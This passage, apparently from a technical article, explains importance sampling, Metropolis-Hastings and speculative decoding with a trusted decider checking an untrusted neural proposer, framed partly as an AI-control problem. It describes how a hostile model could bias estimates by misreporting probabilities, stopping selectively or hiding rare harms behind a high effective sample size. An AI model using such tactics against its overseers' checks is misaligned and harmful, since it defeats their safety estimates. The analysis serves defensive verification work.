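The divergence is measured in *nats* because it uses natural logarithms. It is zero only if the proposal equals the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (2015) that the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of the divergence. In *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), Sanz-Alonso suggested an effective sample size based on the divergence for cases where the mean squared weight is infinite. For the three outcomes, this version approaches 78% of the draws, while the usual formula gives 58%.

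### What "any proposal" assumes

The identity holds only if the proposal gives positive probability to every outcome for which the target probability and f are both nonzero. Suppose the network proposes A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0. C never appears, so the estimate of its probability is 0 however long the run. If the target probabilities are known exactly, the mean weight reveals the problem, because it tends to 0.8 instead of 1. The self-normalised estimator removes this warning sign. Owen pointed out that it also needs a stricter condition, that the proposal cover every outcome with positive target probability, even where f is zero. Here its estimates for A, B and C would converge to 0.625, 0.375 and 0, while the effective sample size would rise to 84% of the draws. A proposal that gives C a tiny positive probability meets the condition, but C can still be missing from any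 run of practical length.

The decider must also have the correct proposal probabilities. Suppose the network draws C with probability 0.05 but reports 0.01. The decider computes a weight of 20, and its estimate for C converges to 0.05 × 20 = 1. More draws make the user more confident in the wrong answer. A hostile network could move this estimate to almost any positive number by changing the probability it reports.

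Correct probabilities are not enough, because the draws must also come from the stated distribution. If the network supplies the draws, it can describe the proposal accurately and then return C every time, which gives an estimate of 4 for a probability of 0.2. The network can bias the estimate even if it only decides when to stop. If it stops at the first C, the expected estimate rises from 0.2 to about 0.63.

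These conditions determine how to divide the work between the network and trusted code. The network may output the numbers that define a proposal, such as a score for each outcome or the centre and width of a bell curve. Trusted code must turn those numbers into a distribution, draw from it with its own random numbers, and weight each draw by its target density divided by its proposal density. It must also set the number of draws in advance. A hostile network can choose the worst proposal that the format allows, but it cannot change the expected value of the unbiased estimator. The network may also see earlier draws before it sets the next proposal, provided that the trusted code computes each weight using the proposal that produced the draw. Each new term then still has expected value μ given everything that came before.

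The trusted code must also enforce positive probabilities. A common choice is the *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Its outputs are positive in exact arithmetic, but e^−1000 is about 10^−434, which a standard 64-bit number rounds to zero. A network that outputs such a score could remove an outcome. One protection is a *defensive mixture*, which Owen traced to work by Hesterberg in 1995. The decider draws from the target with probability α and from the network's proposal otherwise. The mixed distribution gives every outcome at least α times its target probability, so no weight can exceed 1/α, whatever the network proposes. With α = 0.1, the cap is 10. The decider must be able to draw directly from the target, which is usually impossible for a Bayesian posterior. In Owen's overrun problem, direct draws are easy but rarely informative.

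The trusted base therefore includes the code for the target and proposal densities, the sampler and the random number generator. *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (2026) developed a logic for proving that sampling code produces the intended distribution, which would let a proof checker cover that code.

### Learned proposals in probabilistic programming

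Researchers adopted this arrangement for speed, not to guard against a hostile network. A *probabilistic program* is a program with statements that draw random values and statements that record observed data. Inference means finding the distribution of the random values given the data. One test problem is reading a Captcha, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from bots. The program describes how letters become a distorted image, and inference works back from the image to the letters.

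Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, trained a network to propose the hidden values. They ran the program forwards to generate unlimited pairs of hidden values and data, and trained the network to give high probability to the hidden values that produced each piece of data. This training minimises the average KL divergence between posterior and proposal. When the program is run on real data, the network supplies the parameters of a proposal at each statement that draws a value, and the inference engine draws from that proposal. At the end of the run, the engine computes the weight by multiplying the probability of the observed data by the ratio of prior to proposal probability for each draw. The network only sets parameters and the engine does everything else, so the design already divides the work in the way needed when the network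 may be hostile.

Some useful proposals are too complicated for anyone to compute the probabilities of their outputs. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2018), in *Using probabilistic programs as proposals*, considered proposals that are programs with internal random choices, such as a hand-written search heuristic followed by a neural network that models the uncertainty around the heuristic's answer. The probability of an output is then a sum over all the internal choices that could have led to it, and the number of terms can grow exponentially. They proved that the self-normalised average still converges to the right answer when certain random estimates of this probability replace the exact value.

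An estimate of the proposal probability can be right on average and still give weights that are wrong on average, because the weight divides by the estimate. Suppose C has target probability 0.2, and a proposal program flips a hidden fair coin, then outputs C with probability 0.09 after heads and 0.01 after tails. Its overall probability of outputting C is 0.05, so the correct weight is 0.2/0.05 = 4. In the simplest version of the method, the decider uses the probability from the run that produced C. Nine times in ten that run had heads, which gives a weight of 0.2/0.09 ≈ 2.2, and one time in ten it had tails, which gives 20. These weights average 4. If the decider instead flipped a new coin to estimate the probability, the average weight would be about 11. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka reduce the extra noise by averaging the original run with further runs that have the same output fixed.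 The system that records the runs must be trusted, and their proof covers only discrete random choices.

If a network writes the proposal program, we must check that the program covers every possible outcome of the model. A type system can do this before anything runs. *Trace types and denotational semantics for sound programmable inference in probabilistic languages* (Lew, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2020) gives each probabilistic expression a type that describes the sequences of random choices it can make. A program that passes this type check is sound by construction.

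In *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (2021), Wang, Hoffmann and Reps extended the idea to programs whose branches make different random choices, which they said earlier systems did not handle in general. In their example, the model draws a positive number x and, if x is at least 2, also draws a number y between 0 and 1. One faulty proposal draws only whole numbers for x and omits y when x exceeds 10. It runs but can never produce most of the model's outcomes. In their language, the model and the proposal exchange messages. The proposal sends x, the model sends back the branch it has taken, and the proposal sends y if that branch needs it. A *guide type* describes this exchange. If both programs have the same guide type, they can produce the same set of outcomes.

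Wang and colleagues describe guide types as proof certificates. Like the certificates for control systems, these types cover every run. Their algorithm finds the types in a few milliseconds. The types guarantee only which outcomes are possible, so a program with the right type may still give some of those outcomes negligible probability.

### Recent learned proposals

Ecologists who record which species live at which sites often want to compare their table of zeros and ones with all the others that have the same row and column totals. In *One Proposal for Every Margin*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network called MarginFlow to fill in such tables row by row. At each step, a test outside the network determines which rows leave a table that can still be completed. The network scores these rows by type, and a softmax turns the scores into positive probabilities. Each finished table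 has weight 1/q, where q is the probability of generating it, and the mean weight is an unbiased estimate of the number of tables with the given totals.

Five 3 × 3 tables of zeros and ones have row and column totals (2, 1, 1). Three first rows are possible, of which two can be completed in two ways and one in one way. A crude proposal that picks among the available rows with equal probability draws four of the tables with probability 1/6 each and the fifth with probability 1/3. The weights are the reciprocals of these probabilities, 6 and 3, and the mean weight is 4 × (1/6) × 6 + (1/3) × 3 = 5. An ideal proposal would draw every table with probability 1/5, so every weight would equal 5.

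On 1,190 sets of totals outside its training data, MarginFlow reached a median effective sample size of 99.8% of the draws. On the 56 sets where hand-designed proposals did worst, it reached 94.1%, against 10.3% for the best of 31 alternatives, chosen with hindsight. Chen, Li and colleagues could compute the long-run effective sample size exactly for 681 of the sets, and estimated it for the rest from 4,000 draws, which can miss rare heavy weights.

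They also showed why the count should come from the weights. Networks of this kind can learn their own estimate of the total, but training fits it to the average logarithm of the weights, which makes it too low unless the proposal is perfect. On one table with 88 rows, that estimate would have started at about 41% of the true count. The weighted estimate was within about 2% after the first thousand training steps, when the proposal was still far from ideal.

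Other systems let users choose between a network's direct answer and a corrected one. *Learned proposals in trans-dimensional inference are optimal at equilibrium, not during assembly* (2026) states that a posterior taken directly from a network is only as accurate as the network, while sampling remains exact if learning is used only for proposals. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained one network to read a description of a statistical model together with its data and output the mean and precision matrix of a bell-shaped posterior. The trained network does this in about 15 milliseconds. In one calibration test with datasets of up to 1,024 observations, beyond the 256 used in training, its 90% intervals contained the true value only 57% of the time.

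Ko and Domke then used the network's answer as a proposal for self-normalised importance sampling. They made up to 500 million draws per task, which took 2 to 10 seconds. On all 12 real datasets, the corrected results were closer to long reference runs than those of any competing method. Correction helped less when there were more unknowns than in the training range. It reduced the overall error from 0.031 to 0.024 but made the estimated covariances worse. A standard sampler reached an error of 0.012, but took 308 seconds compared with 0.24.

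The bell curve's shape can also limit the correction. The curve is positive everywhere, so it satisfies the support condition for any mean and precision the network outputs. But its tails fall off very fast, and some of the models that Ko and Domke allow have priors with much heavier tails. If the posterior has such tails too, the weights have no upper limit. Owen warns against using a bell-shaped proposal for a heavy-tailed target, and notes that unbounded weights can make the variance infinite.

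Some recent methods change the proposal during the run. In *Amortised Adaptive Importance Sampling*, Carter, Elvira and Whitammer (2026) trained a small network to adjust the proposal as results come in, so it can adapt to a target without being given the target's parameters. *Amortizing Tempered Sampling with Corrected Self-Training* (2026) uses weights earlier, to correct a network's own samples before training it on them. This improves later proposals, but samples drawn directly from the trained network would still need their own weights. Adaptive methods can also lose unbiasedness if they reweight old draws using proposals chosen later. Owen gives an example in which the weights from one round depend on data from future rounds, making unbiased estimates hard to obtain. A decider that lets a hostile network adapt should therefore fix each draw's weight before the network sees the draw.

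## Rejection sampling and Metropolis-Hastings: correcting by acceptance

Importance weights correct an average, but some users need a draw from the target distribution, such as a random encryption key or a sentence from a language model. A decider can produce one by accepting or discarding each candidate with probabilities that cancel the bias in the proposals.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling requires a number M at least as large as every importance weight. The decider draws a candidate x from the proposal distribution q, computes the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and accepts x with probability w(x)/M. If it rejects x, it draws again.

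The three outcomes used above for importance sampling had weights of 0.625, 2 and 4, so M = 4 is large enough.

| Outcome | Target p | Proposal q | Acceptance probability w/M | Proposed and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.15625 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to 0.25, so one attempt in four succeeds. Dividing each entry by 0.25 gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the target probabilities.

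The general proof follows the same steps. The probability that one attempt proposes x and accepts it is

q(x) × p(x)/(M q(x)) = p(x)/M

The target probabilities add up to 1, so an attempt succeeds with probability 1/M. Given that it succeeds, the probability that it returned x is p(x)/M divided by 1/M, which is p(x). Every accepted sample, including the first, therefore follows the target exactly. A bad proposal only makes sampling slower, because each sample takes M attempts on average.

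M is part of the trusted base. If the code uses M = 2 in the example, the formula gives C an acceptance probability of 2, which the code has to cut to 1. C then makes up 11% of the accepted samples instead of 20%, and drawing more samples does not correct this. The decider therefore needs a proof that no weight exceeds M, and such a proof is often hard to find. Neklyudov, Egorov and Vetrov (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings View on Variational Inference and Adversarial Training*, cited this difficulty as one reason to prefer a method that does not need M.

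### The Metropolis-Hastings rule

That method is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. According to Wang (2020), in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*, Metropolis and colleagues first proposed it in 1953 to simulate a liquid in equilibrium with its gas phase, and Hastings generalised it in 1970. It produces a chain of states, each of which depends on the one before. From the current state x, the decider takes three steps:

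1. It draws a candidate x′ from the proposal distribution q(x′ | x), which may depend on x.
2. It computes the ratio a = p(x′) q(x | x′) / (p(x) q(x′ | x)).
3. It moves to x′ with probability min(1, a). Otherwise it stays at x and counts x once more.

As in the self-normalised estimator, any unknown constant in the target cancels.

To see why the rule works, take two different states x and x′. The probability of moving from x to x′ in one step is

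K(x → x′) = q(x′ | x) × min(1, a)

Multiplying both sides by p(x) and moving the factors inside the minimum gives

p(x) K(x → x′) = min( p(x) q(x′ | x), p(x′) q(x | x′) )

Swapping x and x′ on the right only reverses the order of the two terms, so the value stays the same. Therefore

p(x) K(x → x′) = p(x′) K(x′ → x)

This equation is *detailed balance*. If a large crowd of chains is spread out according to the target, then in each step as many move from x to x′ as from x′ to x. Adding up both sides over all x gives

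Σ p(x) K(x → x′) = p(x′) Σ K(x′ → x) = p(x′)

because the probabilities of all the moves out of x′, including staying put, add up to 1. So if the current state follows the target, the next one does too. Statisticians say that the target is *stationary* for the chain.

The derivation assumes only that the decider has the correct values of q, so a neural network can supply q. *Meta-Learning MCMC Proposals* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2017) trained networks to propose new values for all the variables in a block at once, where the blocks follow patterns that recur across many statistical models. The networks only approximate the ideal proposals, but the acceptance rule keeps the correct stationary distribution. In a task of finding names in text, the sampler gave better final results than a standard method that updates one variable at a time.

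### How fast the chain reaches the target

Stationarity describes a chain that already follows the target, but a real run has to start from a different distribution. The remaining error has a simple bound when proposals are *independent*, meaning that they ignore the current state. The ratio a then reduces to w(x′)/w(x), the candidate's weight divided by the current state's weight.

Suppose that no weight exceeds M. From any state x, the chain moves to a state y with probability at least

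q(y) × min(1, w(y)/w(x)) ≥ q(y) w(y)/M = p(y)/M

So each step is equivalent to drawing a fresh state from the target with probability 1/M, and otherwise applying some other rule that leaves the target unchanged. From the first fresh draw on, the chain follows the target. The probability that n steps pass without a fresh draw is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. This is also an upper limit on the *total variation distance* between the distribution of the state after n steps and the target, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event.

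Mengersen and Tweedie proved in 1996 that the distance after n steps is at most (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. This bound falls below 1% after 17 steps when M = 4, but only after about 4.6 million when M = 1,000,000. Wang showed that a sharper analysis cannot improve it much. If M is the smallest valid value, the distance from the worst starting point equals this bound for continuous distributions and shrinks at the same rate, up to a constant factor, for discrete ones.

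Sometimes no M exists, because the weights grow without limit in the tails of the target. A chain in a state with weight w leaves it with probability at most 1/w per step, so it stays there for at least w steps on average, which can be arbitrarily long. *A New Perspective on Reverse Diffusion for Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) notes that, as a result, the chain no longer converges at a geometric rate, where the error shrinks by a fixed factor per step, though it still converges from almost every starting point. When the weights are unbounded but not too heavy-tailed, *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) derives convergence bounds that shrink as a power of the number of steps.

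Neklyudov and colleagues showed that when M does exist, Metropolis-Hastings accepts at least as many candidates as rejection sampling with the same proposal. For the three outcomes above, its long-run acceptance rate is 68.5%, compared with 25% for rejection sampling. But its samples are correlated and follow the target only approximately at any finite time, while each sample from rejection sampling is independent and exact.

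### Wrong proposal probabilities and unreachable states

Like importance sampling, the Metropolis-Hastings rule requires proposals that cover the target, correct proposal probabilities, and draws that really come from the stated distribution.

A chain with two states, A and B, shows what happens when the probabilities are wrong. The target gives each state a probability of 0.5. The network proposes a move from A to B with probability 0.9 and from B to A with probability 0.1. The correct rule accepts a move from A to B with probability (0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.9) = 1/9 and every move from B to A. The chain then moves in each direction with probability 0.1 and spends half its time in each state.

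Now suppose the network's reported proposal probabilities are equal in both directions. They cancel, so a = 1 and the decider accepts every proposal. The chain moves from A to B with probability 0.9 and back with probability 0.1. In the long run it must leave A as often as it returns, so its share of time in A, s, satisfies 0.9s = 0.1(1 − s). Thus s = 0.1, and the chain settles at (0.1, 0.9) instead of (0.5, 0.5). It converges quickly and accepts every proposal, so neither its speed nor its acceptance rate reveals the error.

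The same risk arises when nobody can compute the ratio. Neklyudov and colleagues applied the acceptance rule to image generators, where a program can't evaluate the density of either the target or the proposal. They trained another network to tell real images from generated ones and estimated the ratio from its output. This improved scores on standard measures of image quality. But the estimating network becomes part of the trusted base, and if its estimates are wrong, the proof of detailed balance no longer applies.

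Correct probabilities do not help if the chain can't reach part of the target. The proposals must cover every state and also allow moves in both directions. If the network proposes A to B but never B to A, then a = 0 for the move from A to B, and the decider always rejects it. In the extreme case, the network always proposes the current state, so the decider accepts every proposal and the chain never moves. Neklyudov and colleagues noted that training a network to maximise the acceptance rate can lead to this solution, which is one reason they used independent proposals.

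A chain can also become trapped when it alternates between two rules that are each valid. *Coupling and Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2005) gives an example with four states. A chain using either rule alone would eventually visit every state with the correct frequency. But the first rule always moves the chain from state 1 to state 2, and the second always moves it back. A chain that starts in state 1 and alternates between the rules therefore never reaches states 3 and 4, which together make up three sevenths of the target.

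### Proposals that learn from the chain

Users often want the network to improve its proposals as the chain runs. This is safe in importance sampling if each weight uses the proposal that produced the draw, but in Metropolis-Hastings it can prevent convergence even when every step follows the rule.

Roberts and Rosenthal's counterexample has states 1 to 4 in a row. State 1 has a small target probability ε, state 2 has the far smaller probability ε³, and states 3 and 4 share the rest equally. The proposer suggests a random position within distance γ of the current state, and the decider rejects positions outside the row. After an accepted proposal γ becomes 2, and after a rejected one it becomes 1. This tuning seems reasonable because frequent rejection suggests the steps are too long. With γ fixed at either value, the chain converges to the target.

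Suppose ε = 0.01, so state 2 has a probability of one in a million. From state 3 with γ = 2, the chain occasionally jumps over state 2 to state 1. The next proposal is usually rejected, which sets γ to 1, and the chain can then leave state 1 only through state 2. The proposer suggests state 2 half the time, and the decider accepts with probability 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. The chain therefore leaves with probability one in 20,000 per step, and each rejection keeps γ at 1. In the long run it spends about 95% of its time in state 1, which has a target probability of 1%. As ε shrinks, that share approaches 100%.

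The fault lies in the link between γ and the current state. Detailed balance compares a move with its reverse under the same proposal rule, but here the chain enters state 1 with long steps and has to leave with short ones. Roberts and Rosenthal proved that two conditions together restore convergence, provided that every permitted rule has the correct stationary distribution:

- **Diminishing adaptation.** The difference between one step's transition rule and the next must tend to zero. The rules need not settle down to a final version, and the total amount of change may be infinite.
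- **Containment.** Consider how many steps the current rule would need, if frozen, to bring the chain within a given distance of the target. This number must stay bounded in probability as the run continues, so that the chain does not drift into ever slower rules or ever worse states.

In the four-state example, containment holds because there are only finitely many states and two values of γ. Changing γ with a probability that falls to zero, such as 1/n at step n, is then enough. For independent proposals, a common cap M on the weights guarantees containment, because the bound (1 − 1/M)ⁿ then applies to every permitted proposal.

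These conditions are still the usual starting point. *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (2026) gives versions that are easier to verify and do not require the states or parameters to be bounded. Containment is not necessary, but *The Containment Condition and AdapFail algorithms* (2013) shows that an algorithm with diminishing adaptation but no containment performs very poorly.

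A hostile network may violate these conditions, so trusted code has to enforce them. The simplest way is to stop all learning at some point and count only the samples that follow. Roberts and Rosenthal proved that this preserves convergence if each permitted rule converges on its own. They also suggested adapting the proposals using a second chain that runs separately. This keeps the target stationary, but the alternating example shows that some states could still become unreachable.

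### Speculative decoding

Correction by acceptance is most familiar in language models, where it speeds up text generation. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary and draws one. Each draw needs a full pass through the network, and the next pass cannot begin until the draw is complete. However, a large model can compute the probabilities of several given tokens in a single pass.

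Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used a small draft model to exploit this. The draft model writes a few tokens, and the large model scores them all at once. Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for a token x at some position, and p(x) the large model's. The decider works through the drafted tokens in order:

1. It accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
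2. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement. The probability of each possible replacement is proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), the amount by which the draft model underrates it.
3. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from the large model's probabilities.

If A, B and C from the earlier example are tokens, the decider accepts A with probability 0.625 and always accepts B and C. Accepted drafts contribute 0.5 to the probability of A, 0.15 to B and 0.05 to C. In the remaining 30% of cases, the decider draws a replacement. The draft model gives B and C each 0.15 less probability than the large model does, so each is the replacement half the time and gains 0.15. The totals are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, exactly the large model's probabilities.

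The general proof adds the probabilities of the two ways x can be output. The probability of drafting x and accepting it is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). The probability of rejecting a draft and choosing x as the replacement is the shortfall p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), because the shortfalls of all tokens sum to the overall probability of rejection. The two probabilities add up to p(x). This holds at every position, whatever text came before, so complete texts also have exactly the probabilities that the large model alone would give them.

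In this example, the method accepts 70% of drafts, compared with 25% for rejection sampling, and it needs no bound M. The method works because the decider can list the whole vocabulary and compute every token's shortfall, which it could not do for all possible texts.

The speed depends on the acceptance rate. Suppose the decider accepts each drafted token with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the draft has four tokens. Each pass yields at least one token. It yields a second if the first draft token passes, a third if the first two pass, and so on, so the expected number is

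1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = (1 − 0.8⁵)/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.36

Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on a translation model with 11 billion parameters. A draft model with 77 million parameters made translation 2.6 times as fast with ordinary random sampling, and 3.4 times as fast when the large model always chose its most probable token. When the large model always chose its most probable token, a draft model with 800 million parameters raised the acceptance rate from 75% to 82%, but translation was only 1.7 times as fast because drafting took longer.

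A poor draft model cannot increase the number of large-model passes, because each pass produces at least one token. It can still waste computation. If the decider rejects the first token of every four-token draft, the large model does about five times the usual arithmetic per token kept. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) notes that the output follows the target distribution exactly, however far the draft model diverges from it. With a hostile draft model, this holds only if trusted code draws the tokens from the probabilities the model reports, as in importance sampling.

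Leviathan and colleagues also considered relaxing the rule for extra speed by multiplying q(x) by a *lenience* parameter below 1 before the comparison. With lenience 0.1, the translation speed-up rose from 2.5× to 5×, and no token can appear with more than ten times its correct probability. But the relaxed rule sets no lower limit on a token's probability. If two tokens each have a correct probability of 0.5 and a hostile draft model always proposes the first, the rule always accepts it and the second never appears.

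### The target as a ceiling on quality

Exact correction makes sampling faster but never makes the output better than the target. Suppose the large model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and the draft model 90% of the time. After exact correction, the answers are correct 30% of the time, because the decider rejects the draft model's correct answers just often enough to remove its advantage. Likewise, if the large model gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases, so does the corrected system.

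This limits the method's use in AI control, where the untrusted model is often the more capable one. If a weaker, trusted model supplies the target, exact correction protects the user from a hostile draft model but also removes the extra ability that made the draft model worth using. Checking a certificate avoids this limit because the decider checks the answer directly instead of comparing it with its own attempts.

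The target limits the quality of the samples, but that limit can still be high when the target is not a model that someone can run, as with most Bayesian posteriors. A good proposer then lets the user sample a target they otherwise could not. The quality of the result still depends on how the target was defined, and the proposer only reduces the computation needed to sample from it.

### Combining several language models

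A target of this kind arises when developers have trained separate versions of a language model for different aims, such as accuracy and brevity, and want to blend them. One natural target multiplies the probabilities that the versions give to a complete response, each raised to a power that sets that version's importance, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Computing the rescaling factor would require summing over all possible responses. The usual shortcut blends the versions' probabilities one token at a time, which gives a different distribution.

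Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, illustrated the difference with two equally important models and two-token responses. Both models choose 0 as the first token with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After a 0, they give the same probabilities for the second token, but after a 1, each gives probability 0.9 to a different token. This mismatch lowers the target's probability of starting with 1 to 1/2. The shortcut chooses the first token before the mismatch appears, so it still starts with 1 with probability 5/8.

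Two methods can correct this. Both first use the shortcut to generate several independent responses, and the shortcut's calculations give each response's weight up to a common factor. *Importance resampling* picks one response with probability proportional to its weight. Metropolis-Hastings starts with the first response and considers each of the others in turn as a candidate. In the example, with two responses, importance resampling lowers the share that starts with 1 to about 56.6%, and Metropolis-Hastings to about 53.1%.

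Kurennoy and colleagues proved that, for any number of responses, the output of Metropolis-Hastings is at least as close to the target as that of importance resampling. This holds for a broad family of measures that includes total variation and the KL divergence in both directions. The reason is that limited samples contain too few high-weight responses, and if the two methods share suitably matched random numbers, Metropolis-Hastings chooses the higher-weight response whenever their choices differ.

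The number of responses drawn must not depend on what the decider has seen. In another of their examples, two responses each have proposal probability 1/2, and their target probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the decider stops if the first draw is the response with target probability 1/3, and otherwise makes one Metropolis-Hastings update. It then returns that response with probability 5/8, which is further from the target than the 1/2 it would get with no correction.

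Kurennoy and colleagues measured the gap on short continuations from two trained models, where they could compute every probability. With two candidates and equal importance, Metropolis-Hastings removed 96.8% of the shortcut's average KL divergence from the target, and importance resampling removed 76.0%. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, with up to 17 full responses per problem, the accuracy of the two methods differed by at most 0.14 percentage points, which could not be distinguished from zero.

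Moving closer to a target improves a score only if the target itself scores better, and the same experiments show this ceiling in practice. With 17 responses, Metropolis-Hastings was 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the shortcut. A majority vote over the same responses was a further 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate, because it picks the most common answer rather than sampling from the target. In a test that blended helpfulness with harmlessness, the correction lowered the combined score at two of the three settings.

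Neither method can return a response that the proposer never generated. Kurennoy and colleagues expressed this limit as a bound on every selection rule, including one that knows all the probabilities. If the proposer generates some class of responses with probability r, then a rule that picks one of N independent candidates returns that class with probability at most 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. Suppose the target gives a class a probability of 20%, but the proposer generates it once in 1,000 attempts. With 17 candidates, no rule can return it more than about 1.7% of the time. The number of candidates required can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Many systems let a model choose only among its most probable tokens, which can also cause gaps in coverage. If developers apply this filter only to the blended proposal, it generally removes responses that the target allows, and the correction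 is no longer valid.

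## What a finite run guarantees against a hostile proposer

The guarantees of importance sampling and Metropolis-Hastings hold on average over many runs, or as the length of a run goes to infinity, but a user has a single finite run. A hostile proposer can meet every condition of both guarantees and still make that run misleading.

### A harm that a million draws miss

Suppose a system causes harm with probability 10^−3, and a decider tries to estimate this probability from a million weighted draws. The network supplies a proposal that gives harm a probability of 10^−12 and otherwise matches the target. Trusted code makes the draws and computes exact weights. Every harmless outcome has weight 0.999, and every harmful one has weight 10^−3/10^−12 = 10^9.

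With a million draws per run, about one run in a million includes a harmful outcome. The estimate from such a run is 10^9/10^6 = 1,000, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The estimate from every other run is 0. The average over runs is 1,000 × 10^−6 = 10^−3, so the estimator is unbiased, consistent with the theorem.

| | In a typical run | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0 | 0.001 |
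| Largest weight | 0.999 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Effective sample size | 1,000,000 | about 1 |

The effective sample size is wrong because the formula uses only the weights that appear in the run, and these are all equal. Over all outcomes, the mean squared weight is about 10^6, so a million draws are equivalent to about one direct draw from the target.

The KL divergence, even when computed exactly, also understates how many draws are needed to estimate the probability of harm. In this example it is 0.999 ln 0.999 + 0.001 ln 10^9, or about 0.02 nats. The exponential of 0.02 is about 1, so a draw or two would be enough for averages that depend on typical outcomes. For the probability of harm, the relevant divergence starts from the target conditioned on harm, meaning the target restricted to harmful outcomes and rescaled to add up to 1. That divergence is ln 10^12, or 27.6 nats, which corresponds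 to 10^12 draws. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) uses this conditional divergence to work out how many draws a rare event requires, and warns that a poor proposal can do worse than direct sampling. Here direct sampling would need about 1,000 draws to see harm, so using the network multiplies the number of draws needed by a billion.

The one remaining warning sign is that the mean weight is 0.999 instead of 1, which a decider with the exact target probabilities could detect. But a hostile network can hide the shortfall in noise. Suppose harm also has a minor form with probability 10^−6. The network now proposes the minor form half the time, still gives the major form 10^−12, and spreads the rest over harmless outcomes, whose weights rise to about 2. The mean weight over a million draws then has a standard error of 0.001, as large as the shortfall. The run contains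 half a million harmful outcomes with identical weights, and the estimated probability of harm is 10^−6 with an apparent error of 0.1%, although the true probability is about a thousand times higher.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger in general terms. Forms of an event that never appear in the sample can make the true mismatch arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high, so the observed weights "cannot certify coverage". The true chi-squared divergence, which is the mean squared weight minus 1, does reflect the problem and is about 10^6 in the first example. Sanz-Alonso showed that the number of draws must grow in proportion to this divergence to keep the error of the total weight small. But a decider that estimates the divergence from its own run misses the same rare, heavy weights.

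### What a positive estimate proves

A guarantee in one direction does survive, and it follows from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and has mean μ, it can reach 20μ or more in at most 5% of runs, because otherwise those runs alone would push the mean above μ. An importance sampling estimate z of the probability of harm is never negative and has mean μ, the true probability. So in at least 95% of runs z is below 20μ, which means that

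μ > 0.05z

An estimate of 0.02 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the probability of harm is at least 0.001. The bound holds for any proposal and any number of draws fixed in advance. It holds even if the proposal omits some harmful outcomes, since that only lowers the mean of z. In the example with two forms of harm, the run gives a correct lower bound of 5 × 10^−8 on the probability.

More runs tighten the bound. A single estimate exceeds 1.83μ with probability at most 1/1.83, so five separate runs all exceed it with probability at most 1/1.83^5, which is just under 5%. The decider can therefore divide the *smallest* of five estimates by 1.83, instead of dividing a single estimate by 20. It must not let the proposer pick the largest, since a hostile proposer could wait for an unusually high estimate. To use the largest of five safely, the decider would have to divide it by 100.

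The inequality gives no useful upper bound. An estimate of zero yields only μ ≥ 0. Applying the inequality to the harmless outcomes shows that their probability is at least about 5%, so the probability of harm is at most about 95%.

If the decider can recognise harm and compute target probabilities, a single harmful outcome also proves, without any statistics, that harm can occur, much like a certificate for an NP problem. The outcome's target probability is a lower bound on μ that holds with certainty, although for a long text this is usually minuscule.

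Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) made the same distinction for tests of neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. Finding a violation proves that one exists, while finding none supports only a statistical estimate. Dalrymple (2024) criticised current evaluations of AI models on these grounds in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. An evaluation that finds a problem justifies confidence that the problem exists, but one that finds none gives very little confidence that users will not find a problem with other prompts.

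### Ruling harm out

To bound the probability of harm, the decider needs draws that the network has not influenced. If harm has probability μ, n independent draws from the target distribution all miss it with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ. For μ = 10⁻³, this probability falls below 5% at n = 2,995. As a rule of thumb, n draws without harm give 95% confidence that μ is below 3/n.

Dalrymple and colleagues gave the example that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without intervention, one may conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But at exactly that rate, 37% of such drives would need no intervention, so 95% confidence takes three million miles without one. Dalrymple and colleagues added that even their inference may stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles after getting used to them.

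If trusted code can sample the target, it can add its own draws to the network's run through a defensive mixture. With a 10% share, about 3,000 of every 30,000 draws come from the target. If all 30,000 are harmless, the decider can rule out a probability of harm above 10^−3 with 95% confidence. The network's 27,000 draws may reveal any harm sooner, but if they reveal none, they add nothing to the guarantee, because a hostile network could have chosen harmless draws on purpose. The mixture also limits every weight to 10, so when harm does appear, the estimate's error is bounded in both directions.

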